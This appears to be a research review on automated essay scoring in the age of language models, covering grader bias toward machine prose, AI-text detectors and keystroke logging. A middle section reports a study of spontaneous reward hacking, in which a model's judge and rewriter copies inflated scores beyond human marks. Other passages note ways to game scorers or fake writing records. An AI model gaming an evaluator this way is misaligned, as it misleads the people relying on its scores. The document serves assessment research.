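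*When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation* (2023) found that transformer scorers, such as fine-tuned versions of BERT, gave GPT-written essays marks 10–15% higher on average than human-written ones, although they had been trained only on human essays. Older neural scorers and feature-based scorers gave the human essays considerably higher marks. The study didn't check the marks on GPT essays against a human standard, so it doesn't show which group scored them more accurately. Its result for feature-based scorers is compatible with the ETS result for e-rater, because a scorer can rank machine essays below student essays and still give them higher marks than they deserve.

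*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that language models rated model-written feedback on student work higher than human experts did, and rated feedback by teaching assistants lower. The paper also cites research in which the bias persisted when a different model did the rating, which suggests that models favor familiar-looking text in general. If the same holds for essays, a student could exploit the bias without knowing which model is grading.

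*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that LLM-based essay scorers tend to rate GPT-generated text higher than human text. It also describes a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scorer that matched human raters exactly on 78.3% of essays but tended to overrate the weaker ones.

In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), by contrast, an LLM grader gave machine-written answers 5.6 points less on average than a certified human grader, although the two agreed exactly on about 70% of questions. The answers came from 23 models, which responded to 43 essay questions from the CFA Level III exam, a professional test for investment analysts. Answers about finance are probably easier to check than the quality of an argument, and the grading prompt can change the result, according to the study. LLM graders therefore still seem likely to prefer machine prose on essays,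 but the size of that preference is unclear, and a strict enough prompt might outweigh it.

### Polishing a weak essay

Polishing changes the wording of a student's essay but keeps the ideas. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested roughly the reverse, by giving answers informal or non-native phrasing. Two open models, Qwen 2.5 72B and one from the Llama family, marked the altered essays down severely and consistently, but gave most math answers near-perfect marks whatever the wording. A student who had a model correct such phrasing would presumably recover the lost marks. Neither grader was accurate to begin with, as their marks had correlations of only 0.32 and 0.34 with human marks.

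Rewriting answers at a higher reading level had a smaller effect in *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, but the scorer tested there is meant to ignore wording. E-rater would probably reward polishing more, because it measures errors and word length directly. However, nobody seems to have published e-rater's scores for the same weak essays before and after polishing, alongside human scores for both versions.

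A model asked to improve a student's sentences may also improve the argument. *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) studied learners of English who wrote with help from successive generations of language models. Newer models raised content scores more, including those of weaker writers, whose gains eventually leveled off. The study also criticizes automatic measures that reward the longer words and sentences typical of model-written text. To the extent that the content improved, the higher score fits the text and the problem is authorship.

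### Rewriting against the score

If a student can see an essay's marks, a language model can use them to revise it. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, studied this loop with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a model marked the essay from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall mark, and wrote advice. A second copy rewrote the essay accordingly. After five rounds, three human annotators marked each version, and no annotator saw two versions from the same chain of revisions.

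When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, its marks rose well above the human marks, which fell in the last round. The judge's marks and the human marks both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, human marks leveled off after one rewrite or declined in the later ones. With GPT-4, the judge's marks were still inflated in the middle rounds, but human marks were rising by the end.

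The judge could also see earlier drafts and its own previous comments. When Pan and colleagues had another copy of GPT-3.5 mark each essay in isolation, its marks stayed close to the human ones. Score inflation also became statistically insignificant when the judge and the author saw different numbers of earlier drafts. The most likely explanation is that the two copies came to misread the criteria in the same way as their shared history grew.

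This is mildly reassuring for essay tests, where the grader normally sees one finished essay. But the rewriting model never received the separate judge's marks, so it could not learn that judge's weaknesses. A student with access to a practice scorer could give the model such marks and keep only the drafts that score higher.

No published study appears to have used a language model to rewrite essays for higher scores from an automated scorer with its coherence model or filter switched on, and then had people mark the results. Existing studies do not amount to such a test even when combined. Zhong and colleagues collected human marks but did not optimize essays against a scorer. Pan and colleagues did optimize, but against a scorer with no defense. The designers of the defenses mostly tested them with tricks that a program could apply without understanding the essay.

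### What the existing defenses would register

What follows is therefore mostly inference, with a few measurements to support it.

A coherence model would probably pass an essay written by a language model. Smooth prose should get a high coherence score, and Farag and colleagues' threshold rule flags an essay only when its coherence score falls far below its essay score. Similarly, most of the language models scored higher than human writers on e-rater's organization feature.

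Relevance checks, such as networks trained to spot answers to other questions, should also pass essays written by large language models. Zhong and colleagues measured how similar in meaning a model's essays were when it answered the same question many times. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini each wrote essays that were very similar to one another, which the researchers take as a sign that the models kept to the question.

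That repetition may be more useful to a testing organization than the relevance score. The organization could have several models answer each question before a test, and afterward look for student essays unusually similar to the models' answers. The models' essays overlapped much less in wording than in meaning, so searching for shared phrases would miss many cases. Real students would also use different prompts, and their essays would be less alike than 100 answers to one prompt at a setting that limits variety.

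Adversarial training needs fluent essays with low marks. The ETS essays come with expert marks, which avoids the labeling problem, but almost all of them are decent, apart from the original Llama's. Raters gave only one of the other nine models' 1,800 essays a mark below 3. A scorer trained on those might mainly learn that this style of prose deserves a 4. *Augmenting AI scoring of essays with GPT-generated responses* (2026) added GPT-written essays to the training data, and the resulting scorers performed about as well as those trained on student essays. But the GPT essays stood in for ordinary student work, not for attempts at gaming.

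The evidence on perplexity is firmer. Essays by all ten models had lower perplexity, measured with GPT-2, than the human essays. This supports the earlier inference that Singla and colleagues' filter would probably pass them, because its isolation forest is mainly sensitive to unusually high perplexity. Essays by the two newest commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, had slightly higher perplexity than those by the older ones, so the difference from human essays may be shrinking.

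### Detectors as a new filter

Unlike a perplexity filter that learns only from honest essays, a detector of AI-written text trains on both human and machine writing, so it can learn that unusually predictable text is suspicious. An early ETS paper, *Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (Yan, Fauss and colleagues, 2023), reported two accurate classifiers. Jiang, an ETS research scientist, says later detectors are close to 100% accurate on GRE essays written by ChatGPT.

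Zhong and colleagues extended this work to ten models. They combined each model's 200 essays with 200 human essays written on the same two questions in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They trained boosted trees on either seven e-rater features or a set of perplexity measures, including the perplexity of the whole essay and how much perplexity varied across its sentences. Each time, they trained on four-fifths of the essays and tested on the rest.

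| Essays written by | Accuracy with e-rater features | Accuracy with perplexity features |
|---|---|---|
| The seven 2023 models | 94.8–99.0% | 99.3–99.7% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 99.5% | 91.0% |

Perplexity detectors worked almost perfectly on essays from the 2023 models and worst on those from Gemini, which human raters liked best. In the Gemini test, they missed 12% of the machine essays and flagged about 6% of the human ones. Detectors based on e-rater features lost less accuracy, and they did much better than perplexity detectors when trained on 2023 models and tested on 2024 ones. *AI-generated Essays* concludes that detection could remain manageable in practice, and Hao adds that detectors will need continual updating.

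For e-rater, the features that reveal a machine-written essay largely overlap with those that inflate its mark. A student who tells the model to make mistakes in punctuation and articles may fool the detector, but e-rater should also lower the mark. The size of this trade-off is unclear, because a detector can also rely on features such as segment length, which a student might change without losing many marks.

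The e-rater features caught 197 of 200 essays written by GPT-4o and wrongly flagged 2 of 200 written by humans. At those rates, about half of all flags would be wrong in a real test where one essay in a hundred was machine-written. The false-flag rate is uncertain because it is based on only 200 human essays.

A bigger gap is that Zhong and colleagues tested only unedited essays. They expect detection accuracy to fall when people revise the generated text or mix it with their own, which is most of what a careful student would do. When a student uses a model to polish an essay, it isn't obvious whether a detector should flag it, because the ideas and some of the sentences are the student's. A testing organization would have to decide how much help is too much before it could measure its detector's accuracy.

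Detectors might also wrongly flag non-native writers more often than native ones. People who rely on common words and familiar phrases produce more predictable text, which a detector based on perplexity could mistake for a language model's. Errors in articles and punctuation could protect non-native writers when the detector uses e-rater's features, since language models rarely make such errors. Jiang's team compared how its detectors treated native and non-native writers, but Jiang's short talk on the work doesn't include the result. Zhong and colleagues don't break down their errors by first language. An average false-flag rate of 1% could hide a much higher rate for non-native writers.

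### Measuring depth or supervising the writing

Detectors don't change what the scorer rewards, and Hao argues that automated scorers should also give more weight to the use of evidence, quality of reasoning and depth of analysis. The obvious tool for measuring these qualities is a language model, but it may have the same bias toward machine prose that the measures are supposed to correct. GPT-5's poor record at spotting "slop" adds to this concern.

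The alternative is to control how students write. Where proctoring isn't practical, software that logs each keystroke, pause, deletion and paste may help. Someone composing an essay tends to pause and revise, while pasted text appears all at once and typing copied from another screen should be unusually steady.

A record of the writing process doesn't depend on the essay's wording, so a better language model wouldn't make it obsolete. But someone could probably fake it by typing the model's essay slowly and adding false starts, or by having a program do so. A fluent writer who plans in advance could also be mistaken for someone copying. None of the studies above tested process records against people trying to fake them.

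Detectors and process records do not help where a school permits AI assistance, because there is no rule for them to enforce. A scorer that gives credit for clean prose would reward students for what the tool does easily, and its marks would be a weaker measure of who can reason. Of these remedies, only better measures of argument could still help.
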